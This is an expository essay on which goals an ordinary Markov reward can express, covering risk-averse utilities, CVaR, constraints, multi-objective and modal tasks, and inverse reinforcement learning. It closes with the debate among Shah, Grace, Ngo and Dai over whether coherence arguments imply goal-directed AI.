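Economists more often model risk aversion with a concave utility function, in which each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. Skalse and Abate observe that most people would choose a certain $900,000 over a 50% chance of $2,000,000. An agent that maximises the expected utility of its total return assigns a utility to every history, so it satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, but its choices can still depend on the past.

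Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its total reward, and it can choose either a certain 4 or an even chance of 0 or 9. If it has gathered nothing so far, the certain 4 has a utility of 2 and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.5, so it takes the 4. If it has already gathered 16, the certain 4 has a utility of √20 ≈ 4.47 and the gamble has an expected utility of (4 + 5) / 2 = 4.5, so it takes the gamble.

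Skalse and Abate prove that redesigning the reward can't turn the return into its square root or any other standard risk-averse utility. If two rewards on states have the same discount factor, of at least 0.5, and their returns rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A designer who keeps that order can therefore only rescale or shift the return.

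The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that the environment can't produce. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, the state determines the past, so a designer can transform the return in any way. Skalse and Abate reply that designing such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would no longer lead to the same behaviour in a different environment.

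Exponential utility is an exception if rewards are undiscounted to begin with and the new discount factor may vary. Let U = 1 − e^(−αG), where a larger α means more risk aversion. If a transition t earns r and the rest of the history h earns G, then

U(t·h) = 1 − e^(−αr) e^(−αG) = (1 − e^(−αr)) + e^(−αr) U(h)

This is the equation from Bowling and colleagues' theorem, with 1 − e^(−αr) as the reward and e^(−αr) as the discount factor. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1 if r isn't negative. An agent with this utility can forget its earlier winnings, since they multiply every e^(−αG) by the same number. Skalse and Abate's result doesn't cover this case because they assume a fixed discount factor below 1.

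Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, explain why exponential utility is special. For a Bellman equation to hold, the agent's way of averaging over chance must be compatible with adding up rewards step by step. One test is whether adding a known reward to every outcome of a gamble raises its certainty equivalent, the certain amount that the agent likes equally well, by that same reward. Among curved utilities, only exponential ones pass this test. With square-root utility, an even chance of 0 or 9 is as good as a certain 2.25. After adding 16 to both outcomes, the gamble is as good as a certain 20.25, an increase of 18 rather than 16.

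### Adding accumulated reward to the state

For the other utilities, a modeller can add the reward gathered so far to the state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this quantity the agent's stock. After each reward r, the stock changes from c to

c′ = (c + r) / γ

Dividing by γ converts past rewards into present units. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the last step counts as much as a reward of 1.11 on the next. This update guarantees that

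c₀ + G₀ = γᵗ(cₜ + Gₜ)

An agent that controls the distribution of cₜ + Gₜ also controls the distribution of its return, G₀. The method works for objectives that rank return distributions the same way after the returns are multiplied by γᵗ.

If γ = 1, the stock is simply a running total, and any utility f of the total turns into an ordinary reward on the augmented state, equal to the change in utility:

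f(c + r) − f(c)

With square-root utility, a payment of 9 gives a reward of 3 to an agent that has nothing and a reward of 1 to an agent that has 16.

The stock also helps with the mean minus λ times the variance, although that score isn't an expected utility. The variance is the smallest possible average squared distance between the total and a fixed number b, so the score equals

max_b E[G − λ(G − b)²]

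For any fixed b, the expression in the brackets is a utility of the total. In the gamble with λ = 4, the best b is 1, and totals of 0, 1 and 2 have utilities of −4, 1 and −2. An agent that knows its running total and maximises this utility chooses the opposite of what chance did, as it should. However, the best b differs between policies, so no single utility reproduces the full ranking.

Ávila Pires and colleagues apply the method to risk, constraints and homeostatic goals, in which an agent tries to keep a quantity near a target. They trained a single agent that could reach various final scores in the video game Pong, with the initial stock specifying the score. They also show how to convert their objectives into ordinary rewards on the augmented state. But their method tracks the whole distribution of returns, so it can optimise some objectives that methods computing only expected values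 can't.

### The worst fraction of runs

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of runs. An agent might have to choose between a certain return of 5 and a gamble that returns 0 or 11 with equal probability. At α = 0.5 the gamble has a CVaR of 0, because the worst half of its runs all return 0. At α = 0.75 its CVaR is about 3.67, and at α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, 5.5. An agent that maximises CVaR takes the certain 5 unless α is above about 0.92.

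CVaR also violates independence. At α = 0.5, an agent that maximizes CVaR looks only at the average return over the worst half of runs, and it prefers the certain 5 to the gamble. If a fair coin first decides whether the agent gets its chosen option or nothing, the worst half of runs returns 0 for both options, so the agent is indifferent between them.

A running total is enough memory to maximise CVaR, because CVaR is again the maximum of a family of expected utilities:

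CVaR_α = max_b { b − E[max(b − G, 0)] / α }

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, report that researchers consider this approach inefficient because the running total has an unlimited range. A rival method from 2015 instead records a risk level between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of runs from the present state onwards that belong to the worst cases.

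Suppose α is 0.5 and the agent is equally likely to move to state A or state B. If the worst half of runs all pass through A, the risk level becomes 1 in A and 0 in B. If the worst runs are evenly divided, the level stays at 0.5 in both. To evaluate a policy, the method looks for the division that gives the lowest value at each step. Its inventors believed that it would find the best policy for every starting level at once, but in 2023 other researchers found cases where it returns a policy that isn't the best.

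Godbout and Durand explain that the method fails because the policy may choose different actions at different risk levels. Considering another division of the worst runs can therefore change what the agent does. In their example, the policy takes one action in state A if the risk level is at most 0.5 and another if it is higher. With α = 0.5, the agent takes the first action, and the worst half of its runs all pass through A. To count all those runs, the method would have to raise the risk level in A to 1, but it would then evaluate the other action. It therefore misses the true worst case and overestimates how well the policy does. They prove that the method's errors are always overestimates.

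Godbout and Durand also prove that sometimes no single policy based on the state and the risk level is optimal for every α. In the same example, the agent has three possible actions in A, and the best one depends on whether α is below 0.375, between 0.375 and 0.6875, or higher. For starting levels α of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the optimal policies all give a risk level of 0.5 in A, so a single policy would need to take three different actions in the same augmented state. They recommend training a separate policy for each starting level. Their results don't affect policies that use the running total instead of the risk level.

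### Several objectives

A designer may also have several rewards, R₁ to R_k, with expected returns J₁ to J_k, and a rule that ranks policies by those returns. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward on states can reproduce the ranking only if a weighted sum of the original rewards can. This is because two policies with the same J₁ to J_k tie under the rule, so they must also tie under the single reward. The single reward's return is linear in the occupancy measure, and a linear quantity that stays fixed whenever J₁ to J_k do must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant.

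The result is a version of a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining the preferences of a group. It rules out several common ways of ranking policies, except in degenerate cases:

- by the smallest of the returns
- by the number of returns that reach their thresholds
- by one return, subject to a minimum for another
- by one return, with another used only to break ties

These rules apply to average returns. A designer may instead want a good balance in every run, which can require memory. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example with two kinds of reward, in which the agent's utility is the smaller of its two totals. The agent first receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, then chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 4). If it remembers the first reward, it can always finish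 with (4, 4), for a utility of 4. Without that memory, its utility is 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2.

If only average returns matter, the agent doesn't need memory. It can toss a fair coin to decide the second payment, which gives average totals of (4, 4), although half the runs end with a total of zero for one objective.

### Rewards after deployment

An ordinary agent needs rewards only while it is learning. Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent whose state includes its accumulated reward must also receive rewards after deployment, even if it has stopped learning, because it needs them to update its state. This is easy to arrange in a video game. But researchers who train robots to fold clothes or handle fluids may use thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers to calculate the reward, and the deployed robot may have none of these.

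Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards from the states and actions. But in their example, the model would predict (2, 2) for the first step, the average of the two possible reward vectors. The agent can't tell from this average which objective fell short, so it still gets an average utility of 2.

Lacking reward information can also change which policy is best. Suppose the agent can avoid the gamble by taking a route that always ends with (3, 3). An agent that will see its rewards should take the gamble and get a utility of 4, whereas an agent that won't see them should take the safe route and get 3. Vamplew and Foale therefore advise that if designers expect to lose the reward signal, they should train the agent with the predicted rewards from the start.

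An agent doesn't need a separate record of its accumulated reward if that reward is the same each time it reaches a given state. This may be true in a deterministic environment, or when every nonzero reward comes on the final step.

### Constraints

Bowling and colleagues use an example with four histories to show that a constraint can break both independence and continuity. The following taxi example shows the same thing with different numbers. The taxi's designer wants the highest expected fare, as long as the expected safety margin isn't negative, and ranks any lottery that meets this limit above any that doesn't.

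| Option | Fare | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| wait | 0 | 3 |
| drive slowly | 4 | 1 |
| drive normally | 6 | 0 |
| drive fast | 10 | −1 |

The designer prefers driving slowly to driving fast, because driving fast violates the limit. If each is combined with a 50% chance of waiting, the lottery with slow driving has an expected fare of 2 and a margin of 2, while the one with fast driving has an expected fare of 5 and a margin of 1. The lottery with fast driving now meets the limit and has the higher expected fare, so the designer prefers it, which reverses the original preference and violates independence.

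Continuity fails because the ranking changes abruptly when the expected margin drops below zero. Driving normally is better than driving slowly, which is better than driving fast. Continuity therefore requires some lottery between normal and fast driving to be exactly as good as driving slowly. But any chance of fast driving, however small, makes the expected margin negative, which ranks the lottery below slow driving. With no chance of fast driving, the lottery is better than slow driving, so no lottery is exactly as good.

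The best choice for this taxi is to drive fast with probability ¾ and wait with probability ¼. Its expected fare is then 7.5 and its expected margin is exactly 0. A designer might try to replace the constraint with a single reward, such as the fare plus w times the margin. Driving fast is then always best if w is below 2.5, and waiting is always best if w is above 2.5. At 2.5 the two options tie with each other and with every lottery between them, so no weight makes the ¾ lottery the only best choice.

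### Strict priorities

Lexicographic goals put objectives in strict order of priority. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that preferences satisfying every von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom except continuity have lexicographic utilities, which are lists of numbers compared from left to right. Shakerinava and colleagues extend his result to agents that act over many steps. If preferences are also memoryless, the utility of a history follows an equation like the one for ordinary rewards, but with lists instead of single rewards and matrices instead of discount factors.

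When one kind of disaster is worse than any loss of reward, the agent compares options first by the probability of avoiding the disaster, and then by expected reward. Rewards count only in runs that stay safe to the end, because all runs that end in disaster are equally bad, whatever the agent earned beforehand.

Keeping independence has practical advantages. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite lexicographic problem with discount factors below 1 has a deterministic, memoryless policy that is optimal from every starting state. In a constrained problem, the agent may have to randomise, and the best memoryless policy may depend on where it starts.

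The drawback is that the agent gives up any amount of the second objective for the smallest gain in the first. If the taxi's first priority is its safety margin, it always waits and never carries a passenger. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that objectives with no possible trade-off may be uncommon in practice.

A single reward can sometimes reproduce strict priorities. With any w above 4, the fare plus w times the margin ranks the taxi's four options in the same order as a goal that puts the margin first. No single w works for all lotteries over the options, because two lotteries can differ arbitrarily little in expected margin and a lot in expected fare. But in a known, finite environment, a large enough weight selects a lexicographically optimal policy, because there are only finitely many deterministic, memoryless policies.

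### Objectives with different discount factors

A weighted sum can also fail if the objectives have different discount factors. Suppose a couple, Ana and Ben, decide each year whether to buy something worth 2 to Ana or something worth 1 to Ben. They give each other equal weight today, but Ana discounts by 0.9 a year and Ben by 0.99. For a purchase t years from now, they compare

2 × 0.9ᵗ with 0.99ᵗ

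Ana's purchase is better through year 7 and Ben's is better after that, because Ben's weight relative to Ana's grows by a factor of 0.99 / 0.9 = 1.1 each year and first exceeds 2 in year 8.

If the couple return to equal weights every year, they always buy for Ana and never carry out the second part of their plan. To keep to the plan, they have to track how far the weights have moved, and a reward that depends only on the present purchase doesn't include that information. With these fixed discount factors, they can work out the weights from the year alone. If the factors depend on events, as when an illness makes Ana less patient, the current weight depends on the couple's history. They can store it as one extra number, which they multiply each year by the ratio of the two discount factors.

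The couple's original plan maximises an expected utility over histories, so it satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. But it violates temporal indifference because a year's delay changes how the remaining options compare.

### What an agent could have done

Skalse and Abate also study modal tasks, which concern what an agent is able to do as well as what it does. Their main example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent must avoid states from which it can't return, even if it never actually goes back.

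A reward that depends on the environment's transition probabilities can represent a task such as avoiding states with no way back. In any one environment, a designer can replace it with an ordinary reward, for example by listing all the states with no way back and penalizing them. But when the dependence on the environment makes a real difference, no single ordinary reward works in every environment. For example, if someone fits a kitchen with a door that locks behind the robot, entering the kitchen becomes a violation, although the room and the action are the same as before.

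Such instructions can make an agent more robust. If a simulator underestimates how often a vehicle skids, an agent trained to avoid risky positions may be safer on a real road than one trained only to avoid crashes. Remembering the past doesn't help with modal tasks, because they depend on paths the agent might never take.

Skalse and Abate conclude that ordinary rewards can't capture modal tasks satisfactorily, because listing the states with no way back requires a model of the environment, and a method that needs a model is arguably not reinforcement learning. That argument is too strict, since many reinforcement learning agents learn a model and could use it to identify those states. It is more convincing as a point about specification, because the designer would be giving the agent a rule for computing rewards from a model instead of a fixed reward on states.

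### Other ways of combining rewards

Another repair keeps the states and rewards and changes how the agent combines them. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, replace the sum with other functions that an agent can compute one reward at a time. The discounted maximum, for example, satisfies

max_γ[r₁, r₂, r₃, …] = max(r₁, γ max_γ[r₂, r₃, …])

To compute an average, the agent tracks the number of future rewards and their sum, then divides the sum by the number. To compute a variance, it also tracks the sum of their squares. Each of these functions has its own version of the Bellman equation, and Tang and colleagues adapt standard learning algorithms to use these versions.

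They tested several functions in a simulation of a spacecraft landing on the Moon. The usual discounted sum led to smooth landings. Maximising the largest reward led to aggressive use of the engines and a higher risk of crashing, while maximising the smallest reward led to a cautious descent. When they subtracted the variance of the rewards from the sum, the craft stayed off the ground until the attempt ended. Landing produces one unusually large reward and crashing produces one unusually large penalty, so the agent avoided both.

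This variance measures how much the rewards differ within a single run, and reducing it can increase the variance of the total between runs. In the gamble with payments of 0 or 1, an agent that chooses the opposite of the chance payment always gets a total of 1, but each run contains one payment of 0 and one of 1. If it matches the chance payment instead, the payments within each run are equal, but the total is either 0 or 2.

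Changing how rewards are combined doesn't always remove the need for memory. Suppose an agent wants the highest average reward and can finish with either one reward of 4 or three rewards of 3. The single 4 has the higher average. But if the agent has already received one reward of 0, the single 4 gives an overall average of 2 and the three 3s give 2.25, so the best choice depends on the rewards the agent has already received.

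Chance causes a similar problem when the objective is the maximum reward. An agent that has received nothing so far should prefer a certain reward of 4 to a 50% chance of 6. If it has already received a 5, the certain 4 adds nothing, while the gamble raises its expected maximum to 5.5. Tang and colleagues note that in random environments the expected maximum can differ from the maximum of expected rewards, and leave a full investigation to later work.

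### Are such goals irrational?

A defender of ordinary rewards can reply that many of these goals are irrational or badly specified. The penalty on variance is a good example. At λ = 4, the agent prefers a certain total of 1 to an even chance of 1 or 2, even though the second option never gives less and sometimes gives more. Few people who say they dislike risk want to give up reward just to make their total predictable. A concave utility that always increases with the total expresses the usual concern about low returns, and it never leads an agent to turn down a chance of more reward when there is no risk of getting less.

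The taxi's constraint is open to the same criticism. It limits only the average safety margin, so the best policy is to drive fast three quarters of the time and make up for it by waiting. A designer who wants every trip to be safe should set a limit for each trip.

Bowling and colleagues consider a related objection, that people's choices often violate the axioms, as psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown. They answer that people's behaviour is distinct from their goals, so someone may have a consistent goal and pursue it badly.

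But this defence doesn't cover all the goals that a reward on states fails to express. The agent with square-root utility, the agent that wants balanced rewards in every run, and the couple with different discount factors all satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and violate only temporal indifference. To call them irrational, a defender would have to show that rational people must ignore what they already have. Yet it seems reasonable for a person with savings to take a gamble that they would refuse if they had nothing.

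Some specifications are also outside the designer's control. Godbout and Durand report that banking regulations treat CVaR as a standard measure of risk. If a bank's trading agent has to meet a limit on CVaR, the bank can't replace that limit with a different goal just because CVaR violates independence.

Independence can be disputed on grounds of fairness. A parent with one theatre ticket and two children may think it equally good for either child to have it, and still prefer tossing a coin to choosing one. Independence rules this out, because it requires a lottery between two equally good outcomes to be exactly as good as either of them. A defender can restore the axiom by treating "she got the ticket after a fair toss" and "she got the ticket because I chose her" as different outcomes, but this makes the goal depend on history, since the utility now depends on how the child got the ticket.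 And if a defender may redescribe outcomes whenever a choice seems to break an axiom, no choice can count as evidence against the axioms.

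## If every behaviour maximises some reward, what does the representation say?

Suppose somebody watches a robot and tries to infer from its actions what it wants. If they may choose any reward, they have the same freedom as a defender who may redescribe any outcome. Three constructions always give a reward that the robot maximises, so finding such a reward doesn't show that the robot has a goal.

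### Three rewards that always fit

The simplest reward that every behaviour maximises is zero in every state. Every policy then has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes. This holds for any set of states, and for policies with or without memory. But a zero reward gives no reason to expect one action rather than another, because the actions the agent didn't take were optimal too.

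The observer might insist on a reward that makes the robot's behaviour better than the alternatives. For a deterministic, memoryless policy, it is enough to give a reward of 1 for each action that agrees with the policy and 0 for any other. A designer who wants exactly that policy can use the same reward. The observer can predict every observed action from this reward, but only because they copied those actions into it, and they can't use it to predict what the robot would do in a state where nobody has watched it.

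This construction does not work for behaviour that depends on memory. For example, a reward on steps can make the coffee robot's alternating turns optimal only if it makes every policy optimal.

A utility over histories fits the coffee robot too. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah defines U(h, a) as 1 if the agent's policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent gets 1 at every step, and no other policy can get more. If the observer has seen only one trajectory, an even simpler utility that assigns 1 to that trajectory and 0 to every other is enough.

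Shah's version needs a small correction for tasks that can end early. Suppose the policy ends the task after three steps, earning 3 points. An agent that departs from the policy at the third step and keeps going until step 10 loses one point but collects seven more, for a total of 9. The observer can prevent this by giving no reward after the first departure.

| Reward or utility | Behaviour it fits | Other behaviour |
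|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | any policy | equally good |
| 1 for the policy's action in each state | any deterministic, memoryless policy | worse |
| 1 for the policy's action after each history | any deterministic policy | worse |

### Ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to recover a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) wanted to use this approach to teach machines by demonstration and to discover what reward a natural system optimises. They found that a large set of rewards usually fits the same policy, a problem they called degeneracy.

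For rewards that depend only on the state, the set has a simple description. Oh derives it from the Bellman equation in a lecture on *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The reward for the current state is the same whatever the agent does next, so it cancels when comparing actions. The expected value of the next state must therefore be at least as high after the observed action as after any other.

Consider the three-room robot that always turns towards the office. It has a choice only in the hall, so there is only one condition, V(office) ≥ V(kitchen). Both rooms lead back to the hall, which means that

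R(office) + γV(hall) ≥ R(kitchen) + γV(hall)

and V(hall) cancels. However long the observer watches, the robot's choices reveal only that the office is at least as good as the kitchen.

| R(kitchen) | R(hall) | R(office) | Best turn in the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | office |
| −5 | 100 | −4 | office |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | either |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | kitchen |

The first three rewards all fit the robot, although one of them describes a robot that loves the hall and dislikes both other rooms.

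Ng and Russell suggested using a linear program to find the reward that separates the observed policy from other policies as widely as possible. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this gives the office 1 and the kitchen −1, and leaves the hall undetermined. The rule excludes the zero reward, but it also creates the wide gap between office and kitchen. A robot that barely prefers the office would behave the same way.

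*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the remaining ambiguity exactly. It treats an assumption about how agents act as a function f from rewards to policies. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group when f(R₁) = f(R₂), and no amount of data on the policy can tell them apart. If f gives the set of optimal policies, the three-room rewards form three groups, depending on whether the office is better than, worse than or equal to the kitchen.

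A different f gives finer groups. Suppose the robot follows a softmax policy and turns towards the office 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1, so

β × 0.9 × [R(office) − R(kitchen)] = log 3 ≈ 1.10

With β = 1, the office is worth 1.22 more than the kitchen. The observer can tell how much the robot prefers the office only because the robot sometimes makes mistakes. With β = 2, the difference is only 0.61, so the observer also has to know how noisy the robot is. The reward for the hall is still unknown.

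Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the observer will use the reward. Any reward with the right optimal policies is enough to copy the robot in the same rooms. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that most earlier work aimed only at this kind of imitation, not at acting well in new tasks. Researchers often resolve the ambiguity by adding assumptions until only one reward is left. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) instead describes what remains ambiguous under given assumptions, and extends the 1999 result on shaping to a full list of the changes to a reward that preserve its optimal policies.

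### From expected utility to goals

The same constructions matter in a dispute about advanced AI. According to coherence arguments, an agent whose choices violate axioms such as transitivity will sometimes give something up and get nothing in return, for example by paying to trade in a circle. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent, as if they maximised expected utility. Many people then inferred that a very intelligent machine must pursue goals, and is therefore dangerous if those goals are slightly wrong.

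Shah objects that an agent can maximise some expected utility without being goal-directed, a term Shah deliberately leaves to intuition. Any policy maximises the expectation of some utility over histories, including the policies of a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated list of instructions, but few people would say that these agents have goals.

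He also explains why the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't rule this out. Most of its axioms concern lotteries. If the world is deterministic and an observer only sees an agent choose one history over others, the main requirement left is transitivity, and ranking the chosen history first satisfies it. The theorem is still useful to someone who already has preferences and must act under uncertainty.

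Shah agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, but this is a fact about the people who build machines and doesn't follow from the theorem. He also expects an agent with an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that fits inside a machine must be fairly simple.

Ngo asked whether a narrower definition of outcomes could rescue the coherence argument. The axioms apply to hypothetical choices, whereas an observer sees one agent act for a limited number of steps. Preferences over trajectories fit anything the agent does in those steps, but preferences over states exclude reasonable goals such as playing a song from beginning to end.

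Preferences over states don't reliably exclude anything else either, because no finely described state ever recurs, as the traveller between the three cities showed. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later seems to have changed their mind, but having an ice cream and remembering an earlier refusal is a different state from having one without that memory. An observer can ignore such differences only by deciding which features of a state matter, and Ngo points out that the axioms don't specify which ones.

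If an agent is uncertain about the world, unusual beliefs can also explain its behaviour. A robot that keeps visiting the kitchen may want to be in the office but believe that its hundredth kitchen visit will unlock something a million times better. After 99 visits, it has seen nothing to refute this belief. Requiring beliefs to be "reasonable" would rule this one out, but the term has no agreed definition. Ngo concluded that it is better to stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and to talk instead about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective.

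### Coarser outcomes and rare ties

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, replied that outcomes could be coarser than trajectories without being single states. Two trajectories would count as the same outcome if no optimisation process in our part of the universe is likely to care about the difference between them. A robot that twitches left or right twenty times has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences. If no such process is likely to care which sequence occurs, they are all the same outcome and must have the same utility, so no utility function over outcomes can single out the sequence the robot produced.

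This blocks the construction that rewards an exact history, but not the zero reward, under which twitching is as good as anything else. Dai's proposal is stronger when twitching has a downside that an agent might care about. For example, if twitching drains the battery and the robot could have stayed still, twitching is optimal only if the robot is indifferent to a flat battery, wants one, or gets something else from twitching.

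Ngo answered that the proposal depends on empirical facts about which goals to expect, and that coherence arguments add little once we have those facts. Ngo seems right that the content comes from those facts. But Dai's reading of Yudkowsky's claim isn't empty, and a claim can be worth making even when it rests partly on facts about the world.

One can also reply to the zero reward by ignoring ties. If a reward function is drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that two rival routes tie for best is zero. In the three-room example, a tie would require the office and the kitchen to have exactly the same reward. An observer who ignores such ties can conclude that the alternating coffee robot isn't maximising a reward on rooms.

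How convincing this is depends on where the reward comes from. People who write rewards by hand often use round numbers, such as 1 for success and 0 for everything else, which produce many ties. In Sutton and Barto's maze, where escape earns 1 without discounting, every route to the exit is optimal. A tie is generally a poor explanation of behaviour, but the possibility isn't negligible when a designer chose the numbers.

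### Pressure towards coherence

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) accepts that coherence is compatible with any behaviour but argues that it is still relevant to what behaviour we should expect. A consideration can make some behaviour more likely without ruling out the rest.

Her main argument concerns what happens inside the agent. An assistant program might buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrade to $7 for the morning classes, then accept a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user would then pay $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. An observer can invent a utility function that ranks this sequence of purchases first. But if the program in fact prefers more money and a better membership, and weighs them inconsistently from one choice to the next, both it and its makers have a reason to change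 how it chooses, and a more consistent competitor has an advantage over it.

Grace illustrates the difference between behaviour and motive with two parked cars. The couple in one car are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. She expects the second car to drive off once the couple settle their argument.

She also expects reform to make agents more goal-directed. A creature that will trade a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a rate of about twelve rather than develop a taste for one particular sequence of trades. A fixed rate helps it waste less and so push the world in one direction more effectively. Grace admits that nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

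In reply, Shah agreed that an agent that already cares about something has reason to pursue it more consistently. He objected to an earlier step in the argument, from being intelligent to caring about anything at all. He doubted, for instance, that "caring about things" accurately described expert systems or the language model GPT-3. Grace had assumed that coherence arguments apply only to agents with at least weak goals, so the two largely agreed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary of the debate, also grants that coherence doesn't logically require goals.

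Ngo remained unconvinced, because Grace's argument relies on internal preferences that she doesn't define independently of behaviour. He compared expected utility to a video game character's health points. Health points are related to real health, and one can prove theorems about them, but a surgeon who tried to design a liver to maximise them would go wrong. The objection is fair against the general theory, but less damaging when somebody can inspect the mechanism. If the assistant program stores a price for each feature of a membership and uses different prices in different comparisons, somebody who reads its code can see that it is inconsistent.

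Training can exert a similar pressure. A training process that scores an agent by later results will tend to eliminate an agent that runs in circles, even though some utility function over histories favours circles. This is a good reason to expect the trained agent to care about results, but it relies on knowing how the agent was trained, which is the kind of additional premise that Shah said was necessary.

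### Values over final states

A toy coherence theorem shows, without reference to trades or money, that maximisation can rule out some behaviour. The agent acts in a deterministic world until a fixed final time and is rewarded only for the state it is in at that time. Its choice at each step may depend on the current state and the time.

Suppose the robot can now move from any of the three rooms to any other, or stay where it is, and has one step left. Each policy for that step implies something about the values of the final rooms.

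| From kitchen | From hall | From office | Optimal only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| office | office | office | office is at least as good as kitchen and hall |
| office | kitchen | office | office and kitchen are equal, and at least as good as hall |
| kitchen | hall | office | all three rooms are equal |

The robot in the last row always stays where it is. If that policy is optimal, the kitchen must be at least as good as the office, because the robot stays in the kitchen when it could go to the office. It also stays in the office when it could go to the kitchen, so the two must be equally good. The same reasoning applies to the hall, so the policy is optimal only for a robot that doesn't care where it ends up.

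When more steps remain, the value of a room is the best final value that the robot can still reach from it:

V(s, t) = max V(s′, t + 1), over the rooms s′ that it can reach next

If the robot sometimes chooses A over B at time t and sometimes B over A, then V(A, t) = V(B, t), so the final rooms that its policy reaches from A and from B must be equally good. These equalities can form chains. By the theorem, a policy is optimal only under complete indifference exactly when the chains connect all the final states.

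Inconsistent choices have no such consequence when they lead to the same final room. A robot with 100 steps could wander at random for 99 of them and then enter the office, which would be optimal if it wants to end there. The theorem therefore excludes less than it may seem to, unless early choices limit what the agent can reach later.

This conclusion also depends on there being no rewards along the way. If the observer can add them, a large enough reward for each action the robot takes makes any policy optimal again. The observer also needs to know the whole policy. A single run in which the robot stays in the kitchen is consistent with it liking the kitchen best. To discover that it stays in whichever room it starts in, someone has to start it in the other rooms too.

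### What would refute a reward description?

An observer can make a reward description testable by restricting it before seeing the behaviour, for example by fixing what counts as a state. If the state is only the room the robot is in, and the robot strictly prefers one turn in the hall, it must turn the same way every time. One visit to the office followed by one to the kitchen would refute the description.

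The observer could then add the cup to the state, which makes the coffee robot's behaviour optimal for a reward on deliveries. The change is legitimate if it leads to a new prediction. For example, if somebody takes the cup from the robot's gripper in the hall and the robot notices, it should go back to the kitchen. If it continues to the office, the new description is also wrong. An observer who responds to every such failure by adding more history to the state will eventually arrive at Shah's construction, which nothing can refute.

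Another way is to require the reward to be simple. In 20 steps from the hall, the coffee robot makes ten choices, but a complete policy has to cover all 1,023 histories that could lead to a choice. Shah's utility needs an entry for each history, while the reward "1 for each cup delivered" covers them all in a few words.

Requiring the reward to have a short description rules out almost all possible long runs. Suppose the observer fixes a language for describing rewards, allows only 20-bit descriptions, and has a rule for breaking ties. There are about a million such descriptions, and in a deterministic environment with a fixed start, each predicts one trajectory. A 20-step run with ten two-way choices can go only 1,024 ways, so it may be too short to test whether some simple reward fits. A 200-step run with 100 such choices can go about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways. If the agent made those choices by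 coin toss, its run would match one of the million predictions with a probability of less than 10⁻²³.

The observer has to fix the language for describing rewards in advance, because they could otherwise invent a short name for whatever the robot did. A simple reward also doesn't have to describe a goal in the ordinary sense. "1 for each action whose name starts with A" is about as short as the reward for coffee and just as testable.

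Changing the environment can distinguish these two kinds of reward. Suppose the robot has always turned right in the hall, towards the office. A reward for being in the office and a reward for turning right both explain this behaviour. The owner then swaps the two rooms and gives the robot time to learn the new layout. Turning left would rule out the reward for turning right, while continuing to turn right would rule out the reward for being in the office.

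New environments also reduce the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. In the original building, a robot with rewards of 0, 0 and 1 for the kitchen, hall and office behaves identically to one with rewards of −5, 100 and −4. If the owner changes the building so that the robot may stay in the office, the first robot will stay there and the second will leave for the hall.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls this kind of ambiguity experimental. Representational ambiguity, such as whether every reward has been doubled, cannot be resolved in any environment, and the paper treats it as superficial. When the observer can choose the environments freely, the number needed to remove experimental ambiguity grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of state rewards to find and ε is the permitted error.

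For agents with an entropy bonus, two environments are often enough. If an observer knows such an agent's exact action probabilities in one environment, every reward that fits has the form

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives another reward with the same policy. In a second environment, with different transitions or a different discount factor, the same reward must satisfy another equation of this form. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that the two equations typically leave only a constant undetermined. They fail to do so when some non-constant changes to v in both environments alter the reward by exactly the same amount for every state and action.

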